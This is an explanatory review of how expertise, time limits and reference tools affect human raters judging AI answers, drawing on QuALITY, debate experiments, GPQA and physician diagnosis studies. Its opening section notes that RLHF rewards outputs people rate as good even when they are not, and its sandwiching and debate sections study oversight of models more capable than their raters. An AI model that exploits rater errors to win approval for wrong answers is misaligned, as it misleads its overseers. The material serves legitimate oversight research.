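# How Expertise, Time and Tools Affect Whether Human Raters Approve Correct Answers

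## How approval accuracy is defined and measured

Companies that build AI models pay large numbers of people to judge what the models write. When a question has a right answer, much of the job is deciding whether the model's answer is correct, and people approve some wrong answers and reject some right ones. How often they do so depends on the question, what they know about the field, how long they have, and what they can consult.

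A doctor who rates AI answers in the evenings might have a few minutes left to approve or reject a fluent answer of about 500 words on tenancy law. Real rating work can look much like this. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* (December 2024), Google reportedly told contractors who evaluate its Gemini model to stop skipping prompts that need specialist knowledge, and to rate the parts they understood. A Guardian report, reprinted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), describes a Gemini rater whose time per task was cut from 30 minutes to 15, with about 500 words to read and check per response. In a survey of AI data workers by the American union CWA, more than half of those who work to an estimated time per task felt that the estimate was often too short for accurate work, and 87% said they regularly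 got tasks without adequate training. The union has an interest in such findings, and raters who feel rushed may still judge correctly, but these working conditions are clearly common.

Companies also restrict tools. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several contractors on OpenAI projects were fired for using AI to do their work. Some of these projects involve more than 10,000 people, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, and the rules for contractors who audit others forbid even Grammarly and AI translation.

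The verdicts matter because developers train models on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a sample of a model's outputs. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, then adjust the first model until the reward model scores its outputs highly. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that this rewards outputs people rate as good, even when they are not. Developers also use verdicts to test models. Google told Engadget that it uses its raters' aggregate scores to measure how well its systems work, and that the scores do not directly affect its algorithms.

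Casper and colleagues sort the errors of well-meaning raters into two groups. Some come from haste, inattention or payment per item, and better working conditions could reduce them. Others would remain even with perfect information and extended time, because the task is too hard for the rater. Experiments on expertise, time and tools are largely meant to find out which errors belong to which group.

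A *rater* is a person who judges whether an answer is correct, or which of several answers is. *Approval* is the rater's verdict that an answer is correct. Commercial ratings usually cover style and format too, so a high rating may mean only that the answer read well. To tell whether a verdict was right, a study compares it with a *reference answer*, which usually comes from experts or from readers without a time limit. Reference answers also contain errors, and *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) shows that these errors can make measured accuracy very different from true accuracy. *Approval accuracy* is the share of a rater's verdicts, including both approvals and rejections, that match the reference answer.

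A *moderator* is a condition that changes how closely approval tracks correctness. The three moderators here are expertise, the *time budget* (the time a rater is allowed, or is paid, to spend on one judgement) and tools. Studies of expertise usually compare a *domain expert*, who has advanced training in the question's field, with a *skilled non-expert*, who is able and motivated but lacks that training, and is often an expert in something else.

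### Three different tasks

Experiments on raters use three tasks, and it is easy to carry a result from one over to another without noticing.

In some studies the rater sees only a question, usually with a list of options, and answers it unaided. This measures whether the person knows the answer or can work it out. There is no AI answer to approve, so the result is not an approval accuracy, though it is often used as one. That use assumes that a person who cannot answer a question cannot check someone else's answer to it, which is not always true. For example, a person who could never find the factors of a large number can multiply two proposed factors and see whether they fit. RLHF also depends on checking being easier than producing. Casper and colleagues say its appeal is that recognising good behaviour is easier than demonstrating it.

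Seeing an answer can sway a rater towards it, so a rater's approval accuracy can be lower than their unaided score as well as higher. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) cites 2021 research by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, who found that simple explanations from an AI system generally raised people's trust in it more than was warranted. Teams of a person and an AI system also did worse when the system gave its answer and rationale before the person had tried the problem.

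The doctor with the tenancy question has the second task, which is to judge one finished answer. This is the only task in which a rater can make both kinds of error, approving a wrong answer or rejecting a right one.

In the third task, the rater sees two answers and picks the better one. RLHF for chatbots often uses this task and trains the reward model on the raters' choices. If one answer is right and the other wrong, random guessing is correct half the time. If both are wrong, the rater still has to choose, and the reward model is trained to score one wrong answer above the other. A lenient rater does less damage in this task than in the second, because choosing one answer means rejecting the other.

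### Two kinds of error

Suppose a study shows a rater a set of AI answers and compares each verdict with the reference answer. Let *p* be the share of the answers that are correct, *T* the approval rate on correct answers, and *F* the *false approval rate*, the share of wrong answers that the rater approves (papers often call it the false positive rate). The rater catches the remaining 1 − F of the wrong answers. Then:

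approval accuracy = pT + (1 − p)(1 − F)

The first term is the correct answers that the rater approved, the second the wrong ones that the rater rejected. A company that plans to keep only approved answers will care more about how many of those are right:

share of approved answers that are correct = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

The denominator is the overall approval rate, *a*. It also appears in the third measure, the correlation between approval and correctness:

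correlation = (T − F) × √( p(1 − p) / (a(1 − a)) )

This is the ordinary correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no variables. If approval and correctness are each scored as 1 or 0, their covariance is p(1 − p)(T − F). Dividing by the two standard deviations, √(p(1 − p)) and √(a(1 − a)), gives the formula. The coefficient is 1 if the rater approves every correct answer and no wrong ones, and 0 if the rater approves correct and wrong answers at the same rate. Statisticians call it the phi coefficient, and machine learning researchers call it the Matthews correlation coefficient.

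Accuracy alone is a poor guide, as two hypothetical raters show. Each judges the same 400 answers, of which 300 are correct (p = 0.75). Rater A is lenient and approves 285 of the correct answers (T = 0.95) and 80 of the 100 wrong ones (F = 0.80). Rater B is stricter and approves 240 correct answers (T = 0.80) and 35 wrong ones (F = 0.35). They have the same accuracy, because A's 285 correct approvals and 20 correct rejections add up to 305 correct verdicts, as do B's 240 and 65.

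| | Rater A | Rater B | Approving everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval accuracy | 76.25% | 76.25% | 75% |
| Wrong answers caught | 20% | 65% | 0% |
| Approved answers that are correct | 78% | 87% | 75% |
| Correlation with correctness | 0.23 | 0.42 | undefined |

Someone who approved all 400 answers without reading them would score 75%, barely below either rater. (The correlation would be undefined because the approvals never vary.) B is much better at detecting wrong answers but rejects 60 correct ones, while A rejects only 15. B is the better choice when correct answers are easy to replace and wrong ones do harm.

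For training, the difference T − F matters most because it is the model's incentive to be correct. Giving a right answer instead of a wrong one raises the model's chance of approval by 15 percentage points with rater A and by 45 with rater B. A moderator that raised T and F equally, for example by making raters more generous, would increase approvals without changing this incentive.

T − F also gives a rough estimate of how often a rater would pick the right answer when shown one right and one wrong answer. Suppose the rater judges each answer separately, picks the one they approve, and chooses at random if they approve both or neither. They then pick the right answer with probability (1 + T − F)/2, which is 57.5% for A and 72.5% for B. Real raters can probably do somewhat better, because they can compare two answers that both seem acceptable.

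A and B tie only because exactly three quarters of the answers are correct. If half were correct, A would be 57.5% accurate and B 72.5%. If nine in ten were correct, A would be 87.5% accurate and B 78.5%. A study that used answers from a weak model would therefore rank B first, and one that used answers from a strong model would rank A first, even though neither rater had changed.

The correlation also depends on the share of answers that are correct. When that share is 95%, B's correlation falls from 0.42 to 0.24, close to A's correlation at 75%. Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024), in *Mind your prevalence!*, describe the same problem in software that predicts the properties of chemical compounds. In one of their invented examples, a classifier improves on both kinds of error, with T rising from 0.68 to 0.71 and F falling from 0.15 to 0.11, but its correlation drops from 0.52 to 0.38 because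 the share of positive cases in the test set rises from 60% to 90%. They recommend recalculating such measures as if half the cases were positive.

The safest way to compare studies of raters is to compare T and F directly. A reader can't calculate them from accuracy alone, even when the paper gives p, because that leaves one equation with two unknowns. T and F also depend on the set of answers as well as the rater. Crude mistakes are easier to catch than subtle ones, so a rater's F may not be the same for one model's errors as for another's.

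### Correcting for guessing

Experiments in which people pick from a list of options have a further problem, which is that some correct answers are luck. The usual remedy is to subtract the score that blind guessing would earn and rescale what is left:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Correcting for chance turns a raw score of 60% into 20% on a two-option test, where chance is 50%, and into about 47% on a four-option test, where chance is 25%. The corrected score is the share of answers a person would need to know to get 60% while guessing blindly on the rest.

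*Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow, 2023) traces the idea to a rule that Holzinger published in 1924, which takes the number of right answers and subtracts the number of wrong answers divided by n − 1, where n is the number of options. Dividing the result by the number of questions gives the formula above, provided that the person answers every question. Of the 21 scoring rules that Kanzow and colleagues found in the literature, this is the only one whose expected score, at a given level of knowledge, does not depend on the number of options. That makes it useful for comparing a two-option experiment with a four-option one, though it does not change who did better within a single experiment.

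Most people have partial knowledge, but the correction for guessing assumes that a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses blindly. A rater who can always rule out two of four options and then guesses scores 50% on average, which the correction turns into 33%, even though the rater never knew the answer. The corrected figure is best read as distance above chance on a common scale. Reading it as the share of questions the person knew is risky, especially for skilled non-experts, who are good at eliminating options.

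Correcting for chance takes more care with approvals, because it is not obvious what "chance" should be. Raters A and B are both 76.25% accurate. Their corrected score is 52.5% if chance means a coin toss, but 5% if it means approving everything, which is 75% accurate on their set. Neither version separates A from B, because the correction only rescales accuracy and theirs is equal. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, both baselines score 50%, so the choice between them does not matter, and the corrected score is exactly T − F, which is 15% for A and 45% for B.

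### Sandwiching

All these measures need a reference answer, and the hardest case for human raters is a model that knows more than anyone who could supply one. *Sandwiching* is an experimental design for studying that case while experts can still check the result. It uses a model that is more capable at some task than a group of non-experts but less capable than a group of experts. The researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues ran the first such experiment by having non-experts question an unreliable chat assistant. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model by any method they like, but without any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. In an example that Bowman and colleagues borrow from Cotra, people without medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model without asking a clinician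 or consulting the medical literature. The experts judge how well the non-experts did only at the end. Their judgment measures the method and must not influence it, because no expert could provide such a judgment for a model more capable than all of them.

Few experiments need live experts for this last step. If the questions are multiple-choice and have known answers, researchers can score the non-experts against the answer key, as Bowman and colleagues did. This is cheaper than paying experts, but it limits the design to questions with one unambiguous answer. Participants can also serve as non-experts because they lack time rather than knowledge. For one of their two tasks, Bowman and colleagues chose questions about short stories that a college-educated reader can answer after reading the whole text, and then gave participants too little time to read it.

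## Time limits on questions about long texts

Questions about long texts let researchers study the effect of time almost in isolation, because raters can find the answers by reading the text, without special training or a search engine. If the same people do far worse with a minute than with an hour, lack of time is the likely reason.

Bowman and colleagues took their short stories from a dataset that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) presented in *QuALITY*. The dataset is meant to test how well language models understand long documents, but building it required a large experiment on people.

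### Forty-five seconds or an hour

The passages in QuALITY average 5,159 tokens, or roughly 4,000 words. Most are fiction, largely science fiction, and the rest are magazine articles and other non-fiction. Freelance writers, most of them with a background in literature or teaching, read each passage in full and wrote questions with four options. They earned a bonus for every question that people got right when they had enough time but wrong when they were rushed.

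Pang and colleagues recruited 45 raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to check the questions. Raters had to pass a reading test, which fewer than a third of the 148 candidates did. The same pool did both the timed and untimed work.

In the timed task, five raters answered each question. Raters could study the question and its options for as long as they liked before pressing a button to reveal the passage. They then had 40 seconds to skim it or search it for keywords. After the passage disappeared, they had 5 more seconds to choose an answer. Failing to choose counted as a wrong answer.

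In the untimed task, three to five raters read the whole passage and answered all 20 questions about it, which took 50 to 60 minutes. The reference answer to each question is the majority choice among these raters and the question's writer. Pang and colleagues removed questions that had no majority answer or that most raters found ambiguous or unanswerable, which left 6,737 of 7,620.

On 49.9% of these questions, most of the timed raters were wrong. Pang and colleagues then had three raters who hadn't seen the passage before answer each of 367 questions without a time limit. Their majority vote matched the reference answer 93.5% of the time.

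That 93.5% is the score of three people voting together, so it should not be compared directly with the score of one timed rater. A single timed rater was right 48.2% of the time. The nearest untimed equivalent is 91.2%, which is slightly inflated because each rater's own answer helped to decide the reference answer. The untimed raters also had more to gain from being right, since their bonus per question was $0.50 instead of $0.20 and they lost the work if they fell below 75%. But the timed raters were clearly trying, since they scored 83.8% on check questions that the researchers wrote to be answerable within the limit. Bonuses and scoring can't explain a gap of more than 40 points, and most of it is probably due to time.

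It is also probably larger than the gap on ordinary questions about long texts, because the writers were paid to make time matter.

### Why the hard half exaggerates the effect

Pang and colleagues call a question hard if most of its five timed raters got it wrong. With no time limit, the new raters' majority vote scored 89.1% on the hard half and 97.0% on the easy half. Comparing that 89.1% with timed accuracy on the same questions would be misleading, because at most two of the five timed raters could be right on each hard question. This limits timed accuracy on the hard half to 40%, regardless of how much time matters in general.

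Luck also affects which questions are labelled hard. A question that each timed rater has an even chance of getting right has an even chance of being labelled hard, and if it is, five new raters with the same 45 seconds would still average 50% on it. If nobody can find the answer in time and all five raters guess blindly, the question still has about a one in ten chance of being labelled easy. The figures for the whole dataset avoid this problem because they don't depend on the sorting.

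Even with no time limit, the new raters' vote was wrong on 10.9% of hard questions, against 3.0% of easy ones, so time is not the only thing that makes the hard half hard. The hard questions do not need much more of the text. Untimed raters judged that at least a third of the passage was necessary 26.1% of the time for hard questions and 21.7% for easy ones. Whether a search can find the answer seems to matter more. In a sample of 500 questions, 15 asked the reader to finish a phrase, the type of question for which a keyword search works best, and 12 of those were in the easy half.

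### Two minutes instead of one

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people slightly more time in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, though they were testing whether arguments help a rater who cannot read the whole text. They used a simple form of *debate*, in which two advisers argue for opposing answers and the rater picks one.

They took questions from a draft of QuALITY and cut the four options to two, the correct one and a wrong one that had tempted earlier raters. For each option, a freelance writer who had the full story wrote an argument of up to 500 characters and chose one to three short quotations to support it. The writers earned more when raters picked their option, and the most when that option was wrong.

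In the main experiment, 194 raters had 90 seconds with the story and then up to 30 seconds to choose an answer after it disappeared. They saw the story alone, with the quotations for both options, or with both the quotations and the arguments. Raters moved between these conditions but never saw the same question twice.

Quotations from the story improved raters' scores, but adding arguments did not improve them further. On the questions whose wrong option had tempted both hurried and careful readers, about half of the total, raters scored 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. Raters could click a quotation to go to the relevant part of the story instead of searching for it. Shorter evidence seems to save time in other work too. In *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025),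 people who judged claims from summaries of the evidence took much less time than people who had the full documents, and did about as well.

Parrish and colleagues tried different time limits on a separate pool of about 55 raters, who judged the arguments while the writers were still producing them. Accuracy was very slightly higher at 90 seconds than at 60 and, if anything, a little lower at 120 than at 90. The comparison is rough, because the limits changed from round to round while the raters gained practice and the writers got feedback on which arguments had worked. No round included both the 60-second and the 120-second limit. Even so, a large benefit from the extra minute would probably have shown up.

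One reason it made so little difference is that most people didn't use all the time they had. In the main experiment, the median rater finished in 69 seconds with the story alone and in under a minute with quotations. Their pay gave them little reason to take longer. They earned $0.15 per question plus $0.40 if they were right, so someone who was right 65% of the time and took 90 seconds per question made $16.40 an hour. At that rate, spending another 30 seconds on a question would lose them about 14 cents in earnings, assuming there was always another question to answer. The extra time would have to raise the chance of a correct answer by 34 percentage points to pay for itself.

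Raters who took longer on average were no more accurate than the others. This is weak evidence that time doesn't help, since slow raters may be people who find the task harder and would do even worse if they hurried. The result can also depend on which part of the time a study measures. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected suggested annotations, some with planted errors. Their total time on the task did not correlate with accuracy, but those who spent longer on the annotating itself were more accurate.

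### Five minutes and a second round of arguments

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) addressed two possible objections to the single-turn experiment, that the raters were too rushed and that the two sides never answered each other. Raters had up to five minutes per judgement, and new writers added a counter-argument to each argument. The raters were the best 16 of 32 freelancers in a pilot.

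Each rater judged every question twice, first with the opening arguments and again after seeing the counter-arguments. In a comparison condition, raters saw only the story and the quotations. Raters answered on a slider whose midpoint meant abstaining. At first, the bonuses made abstaining worthwhile only if raters were less than about 60% sure.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
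| First judgement, quotations only | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| First judgement, with arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| Second judgement, quotations only | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Second judgement, with counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

The arguments again did not help. Raters who saw them were wrong slightly more often, though the difference was not statistically significant. It disappeared when Parrish and colleagues changed the bonuses to make abstaining worthwhile unless a rater was at least 75% sure.

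The two quotations-only rows are the most interesting for the effect of time. The same people returned to the same questions with up to five more minutes and some further quotations, and their accuracy did not change. But there is no sign that they used the time to read the story. In the pilot, where they could have the story for up to five minutes, the selected raters spent a median of 117 seconds.

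### The speed-accuracy curve

Psychologists have a standard equation for how accuracy grows with time:

d′(t) = L(1 − exp(−b(t − t0))) for t > t0, and 0 before that

*On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* credits it to the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren, who published it in 1977. The quantity d′ ("d-prime") measures how well someone tells two things apart. For a rater, it is z(T) − z(F), where T and F are the approval rates on correct and wrong answers and z converts a rate into standard deviations on the normal curve. A rater who approves correct and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0. The lenient rater A from the earlier example has a d′ of 0.80, and the stricter rater B has a d′ of 1.23.

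The delay t0 is the time before the rater has any useful information. With a long story, it includes opening the text and finding a promising passage. The rate b is how quickly accuracy then rises, which should depend on reading speed, skill at searching, and help such as quotations. The ceiling L is the highest accuracy the rater can reach, however much time they have, if the question is ambiguous or they don't understand the story. *Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction* explains that accuracy reaches about 63% of its ceiling at time t0 + 1/b. Each further period of 1/b closes 63% of the remaining gap.

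The equation comes from laboratory tasks that last seconds or less, so it may not carry over to reading a story. Trying it here requires a version that works with percentages. *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* uses the same curve for the share of correct answers, starting from the score expected from guessing. With a ceiling added, this amounts to replacing d′ with the score corrected for guessing. The corrected score was 31% for single raters with 45 seconds and 91% for the vote of three raters with no time limit.

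If t0 is zero and 91% is the ceiling, a curve through those two points has a 1/b of about 109 seconds. It predicts that doubling the time from 60 to 120 seconds would raise accuracy on two-option questions from 69% to about 80%, and a larger t0 would make the predicted rise steeper. Parrish and colleagues saw almost no rise. The same curve predicts 89% on four-option questions after five minutes, but Bowman and colleagues' unaided participants, who had up to five minutes, scored 48.6%, about the same as the original raters in 45 seconds.

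So one curve of this kind does not fit, but two might, one for searching and one for reading. Searching for keywords starts to help within seconds and then stops helping, because a question that the first few searches can't answer probably needs the context. Reading takes much longer to help. At 250 words a minute, a 5,000-word story takes 20 minutes, so a rater can read a tenth of it in two minutes and a quarter in five. On this account, raters with one, two or five minutes have all gained nearly as much as they can from searching, and accuracy rises again only when they have time to read the whole story.

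A rival explanation comes from Pew (1969), who found in *The Speed-Accuracy Operating Characteristic* that in many tasks the log-odds of a correct answer rise in a straight line with time, so accuracy has no ceiling short of certainty. If the untimed session lasted 55 minutes, a straight line through the same two points predicts a gain of only about one percentage point between 60 and 120 seconds, and 54% accuracy after five minutes. That is much closer to what happened. However, it also implies that people would get 47% right without opening the story, far above the 25% expected from blind guessing. This is more plausible than it sounds, since the best language model that Pang and colleagues tested on the questions and options alone got 43.3%.

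These explanations lead to different advice about time limits. If accuracy follows Pew's line, every extra minute helps a little. If searching and reading have separate curves, going from two minutes to five barely helps, but going from five to twenty helps a lot. Scores at ten and twenty minutes would help show which explanation is right, but none of these experiments has any.

Both also treat *t* as the time a rater spends, but a time limit sets only the maximum. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by making people respond within a fraction of a second of a tone. In the story experiments, many raters left early, so some of the flat stretch may have occurred because a longer limit did not lead to more reading.

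### How far the scores can be compared

Correcting for guessing puts the main results on one scale:

| Study | Time limit | Options | Accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pang and colleagues, story only | 45 seconds | 4 | 48.2% | 31% |
| Parrish and colleagues, story only | 90 seconds | 2 | 68.0% | 36% |
| Parrish and colleagues, with quotations | 90 seconds | 2 | 73.3% | 47% |
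| Parrish and colleagues, with quotations | 5 minutes | 2 | 81.4% | 63% |
| Pang and colleagues, vote of three | None | 4 | 93.5% | 91% |

The last column rises steadily with time, but the rise can't all be credited to time. The 63% comes from 16 people whom Parrish and colleagues had selected because they were good at the task. It also leaves out questions on which the raters abstained, which were probably harder than average. The two-option questions paired the right answer with an especially tempting wrong one, so raters could be fooled into doing worse than chance, which the correction assumes doesn't happen.

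Over the six rounds of work on QuALITY, accuracy in the 45-second task rose from 39.5% to 58.4%, which is larger than any gain from an extra minute. Raters probably got better at searching with practice, although the removal of weak raters may have contributed.

Time per judgement can be a misleading measure. The untimed raters spent about an hour on 20 questions, or roughly three minutes each, while the two-turn raters could spend five minutes on a single judgement. The untimed raters did better because they had read the story, which they had to do only once for all 20 questions. A company that wants accurate verdicts on long documents might therefore get more for its money by giving each rater many questions about one document than by raising the time limit on each question.

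### Recent experiments that vary time

Recent studies of people judging AI answers often use a fixed time limit, such as about three minutes in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026). *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of annotation practice, concludes that strict limits on viewing time make work worse and annotators less satisfied. Two experiments from 2026 vary the time, but neither asks people to approve or reject a finished answer.

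Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people a set of conflicting documents about a civic decision and either 10 or 30 minutes to write a reasoned recommendation. The longer limit substantially improved the essays of people who worked alone or who got a chatbot only for the last third of the session. People who had the chatbot from the start gained very little from the extra 20 minutes. They also remembered less of the documents than people who began alone with the same 30 minutes, which suggests they read them less carefully. This fits the idea that time helps when people spend it reading. But the study measured essay quality, so we can infer little from the size of the effect about right and wrong verdicts.

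Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied a task closer to the rater's. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. The experts worked under time pressure for half of the images in each session. Under pressure, they moved further towards the AI's estimate, but even then their own first estimates influenced their final answers slightly more than the AI's did.

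In about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had been right on their own switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Time pressure did not make these switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. There were only about 39 switches among the 560 assisted estimates across both time conditions, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase in their frequency.

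## Expert-level questions that non-experts miss even with web search

Anyone who reads a whole QuALITY story can answer most of the questions about it, but an untrained person may fail questions that need years of training, even with plenty of time and web search. The best-known collection of such questions is GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), which David Rein and colleagues built in 2023 to test AI models.

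### Half an hour with a search engine

Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote four-option questions in their own fields. Two other experts in the same field tried each question, and the writer could revise it after the first expert's attempt. Three skilled non-experts also tried it, with unrestricted access to the web. According to From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*, the non-experts were PhD candidates in other fields.

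The non-experts spent more than 35 minutes per question on average, partly out of interest and partly because correct answers earned large bonuses. They still got only 34% right, while the experts got 65% and blind guessing would get 25%.

Corrected for guessing, those scores are 12% for non-experts and 53% for experts. Raters who had 45 seconds with a QuALITY story scored 31% on the same scale. The questions are too different for a close comparison, but half an hour of searching clearly helped GPQA's non-experts less than a quick skim helped QuALITY's raters.

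Many summaries add that experts scored 74% after allowing for their own mistakes. Experts disagreed with the question's writer 35% of the time, and in about a quarter of those cases they said, or their comments showed, that they had made a mistake. Counting these cases as agreement raises the score from 65% to 74%. The adjusted score may be slightly too high, because some experts may have deferred to the writer once they knew the intended answer. The remaining 26% consists of flawed questions and expert mistakes that nobody recognised.

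This is fairly clean evidence about expertise, because the non-experts did worse despite taking about twice as long as the roughly 15 minutes the project budgeted for each expert's attempt. The size of the gap is less informative, because the project aimed to collect questions that people couldn't answer with a search engine. Non-experts would probably do better on ordinary questions in the same fields.

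GPQA provides much weaker evidence about the effect of search. Every non-expert could search, so there is no score for non-experts without the web. They might have scored 25% without it, or 33%. The experiment shows that searching didn't make up for missing expertise, but it may still have helped a good deal.

### Finding a fact and using it

A web page can supply a fact, but the reader has to know which fact the question needs and how to use it. One GPQA question asks how to write a quantum state after a certain kind of noise has acted on it. An expert who got it wrong said afterwards that a shortcut was to eliminate the options that break either of two conditions any valid answer must meet. Both conditions are in textbooks and online, but a biologist who reads the relevant page will find many other facts there too, and nothing on the page indicates that those two settle this question.

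From the New World instead interprets GPQA as a test of retrieving information that search engines are bad at finding. If that is right, non-experts failed because they never found the right page, and a better search engine would help them a lot. GPQA can't show whether this is true, because nobody gave the non-experts the right page to see whether they could use it.

AI systems provide some evidence that finding the relevant page isn't enough. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. One problem concerns a black string, a stretched-out relative of a black hole, in four-dimensional spacetime. A published paper solves a very similar problem in five dimensions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 both used formulas from that paper without adapting them to four dimensions, and got the answer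 wrong. One of that paper's own authors needed about a day to adapt the calculation correctly. Chandra and colleagues estimate that, before AI agents, other experts would have needed several days.

In another case, a search seems to have caused the mistake. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 found a relevant paper and used the paper's starting data instead of the data specified in the problem. Without web access, it didn't make that error on the same problem.

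Losing web access hardly changed the agents' overall scores. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 problems with search and 46 without, Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way, and GLM 5.3 solved 21 with search and 26 without. Each agent had only one run per condition, so differences of this size could be due to chance. Chandra and colleagues think the models have memorised much of the physics literature. People haven't, and would make no progress on some of these problems without looking things up. The agents' mistakes are therefore better evidence about the second step, using what a search finds, than about how much a person gains from searching.

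### Doctors with reference material

In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, Microsoft tested its diagnostic system MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and compared it with generalist physicians. According to KultureGeek's *MAI-DxO*, physicians without outside resources diagnosed 22% of cases correctly, and those who could consult medical books and the internet diagnosed 36%. MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% correctly.

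*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes the task. A physician reads two or three sentences about a patient, asks questions and orders tests through a chat window, and then commits to one diagnosis. An AI model has the patient's file and reveals only what the physician asks for. The physician gets no list of possible answers, so guessing would score close to zero and the percentages need no correction for guessing.

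The 21 physicians in that version had a median of 12 years of experience. They were right on 19.9% of their cases, and the best reached 41%. All were generalists, who in practice might refer patients like these to a specialist. They fall somewhere between domain experts and skilled non-experts, since they have long medical training but not in the narrow field each case requires. The study didn't test specialists, so it can't show how much of the gap specialist knowledge would close.

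If the physicians with and without references were otherwise alike, reference material raised accuracy by 14 points, a substantial gain, though physicians with references still got almost two thirds of the diagnoses wrong. The gain may also overstate how much references help medical reasoning. Nori and colleagues banned searching because the original cases are online with their diagnoses, and because some search engines now show AI-written summaries. Unless the later study blocked both, some physicians may have found the diagnosis online rather than reasoning to it.

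The physicians may also have stopped when more time would still have helped, like the QuALITY raters who left early. Nori and colleagues set no time limit, but they asked the physicians to complete as many cases as possible, and the physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each.

The same system and a group of physicians also worked on 325 less unusual cases from emergency departments. Physicians who could consult reference material got 46.8% of these right, compared with 36.1% of the journal's cases, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*.

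### How the Diamond subset builds in failure

GPQA's main set has 448 questions, which Rein and colleagues selected from a larger pool. The scores of 34% and 65% are for the full, unfiltered pool, which makes them the fairest figures available. Most AI developers, however, report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions.

A question qualifies for Diamond if both experts answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear mistake. Most of the non-experts must also have answered it incorrectly, a rule that Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) restate in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*. Each question had three non-experts, so at most one could be right, and their score on Diamond could not exceed 33.3%, whatever their ability.

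Even so, sources often attribute the whole pool's scores to Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, for example, describes Diamond as the most challenging 198 questions, on which skilled non-experts "only reach 34% despite web access". That score is slightly higher than Diamond's selection rule allows.

A simple model shows how much the rule can exaggerate. Suppose all questions are equally hard, so that each non-expert has the same chance, *q*, of getting any of them right. The probability that a question passes the non-expert part of the rule is

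(1 − q)³ + 3q(1 − q)²

The first term is the probability that all three are wrong, and the second is the probability that exactly one is right. The three people's average score on the questions that pass is a third of the second term divided by the sum of the two terms, which simplifies to q/(1 + 2q).

| Real chance of a correct answer | Questions that pass | Same people's score on those questions |
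| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 84% | 17% |
| 34% | 73% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |

In the last row, people who can answer half of all questions appear to do no better than blind guessing. As with the hard half of QuALITY, the rule has selected questions on which they were unlucky, and three new non-experts would score 50% on the same questions.

Questions differ in difficulty, so Diamond is probably harder for non-experts than the whole pool, but only a new group of non-experts could show how much harder. The selection rule keeps questions that experts got right, which inflates the original experts' scores on Diamond, while selection lowers the original non-experts' scores. Subtracting one group's score from the other's would therefore exaggerate the effect of expertise.

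### When the reference answer is wrong

The people who write and check the answer key for questions this hard also have limited knowledge and time, and they make mistakes. The discussion so far has assumed that the key is correct.

For GPQA's whole pool, the 74% agreement among experts suggests that up to 26% of questions could be flawed. Diamond should be much better, because for every question at least one independent expert, and usually two, chose the writer's answer. Experts can still agree for the wrong reasons or overlook a fault, as the quantum question shows. The second expert to check it pointed out that its wording wrongly attributed to a quantum state a property that only a process acting on states can have. The writer had already used the single round of revision, so the wording stayed. The question also contains an incorrect formula, although a physicist who spotted it could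 still tell which option was meant to be right.

People who later worked with Diamond found other reasons to doubt some of its answers. According to *FindTheFlaws* (2025), which reworks 191 of its questions, an original checker had expressed doubt about the answer to several of them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a statistical method that searches for bad answer keys by looking for questions with an odd pattern of right and wrong answers across many AI models. It flagged six of the 165 Diamond questions it covered. On these, weak models tended to answer almost at random, while stronger ones converged on the same "wrong" option. The key could be wrong, or the option could be an excellent trap, which is what GPQA's writers were trying to produce. Because non-experts cannot reliably decide such cases, the audit treated all of GPQA's answer keys as correct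 when it scored its method.

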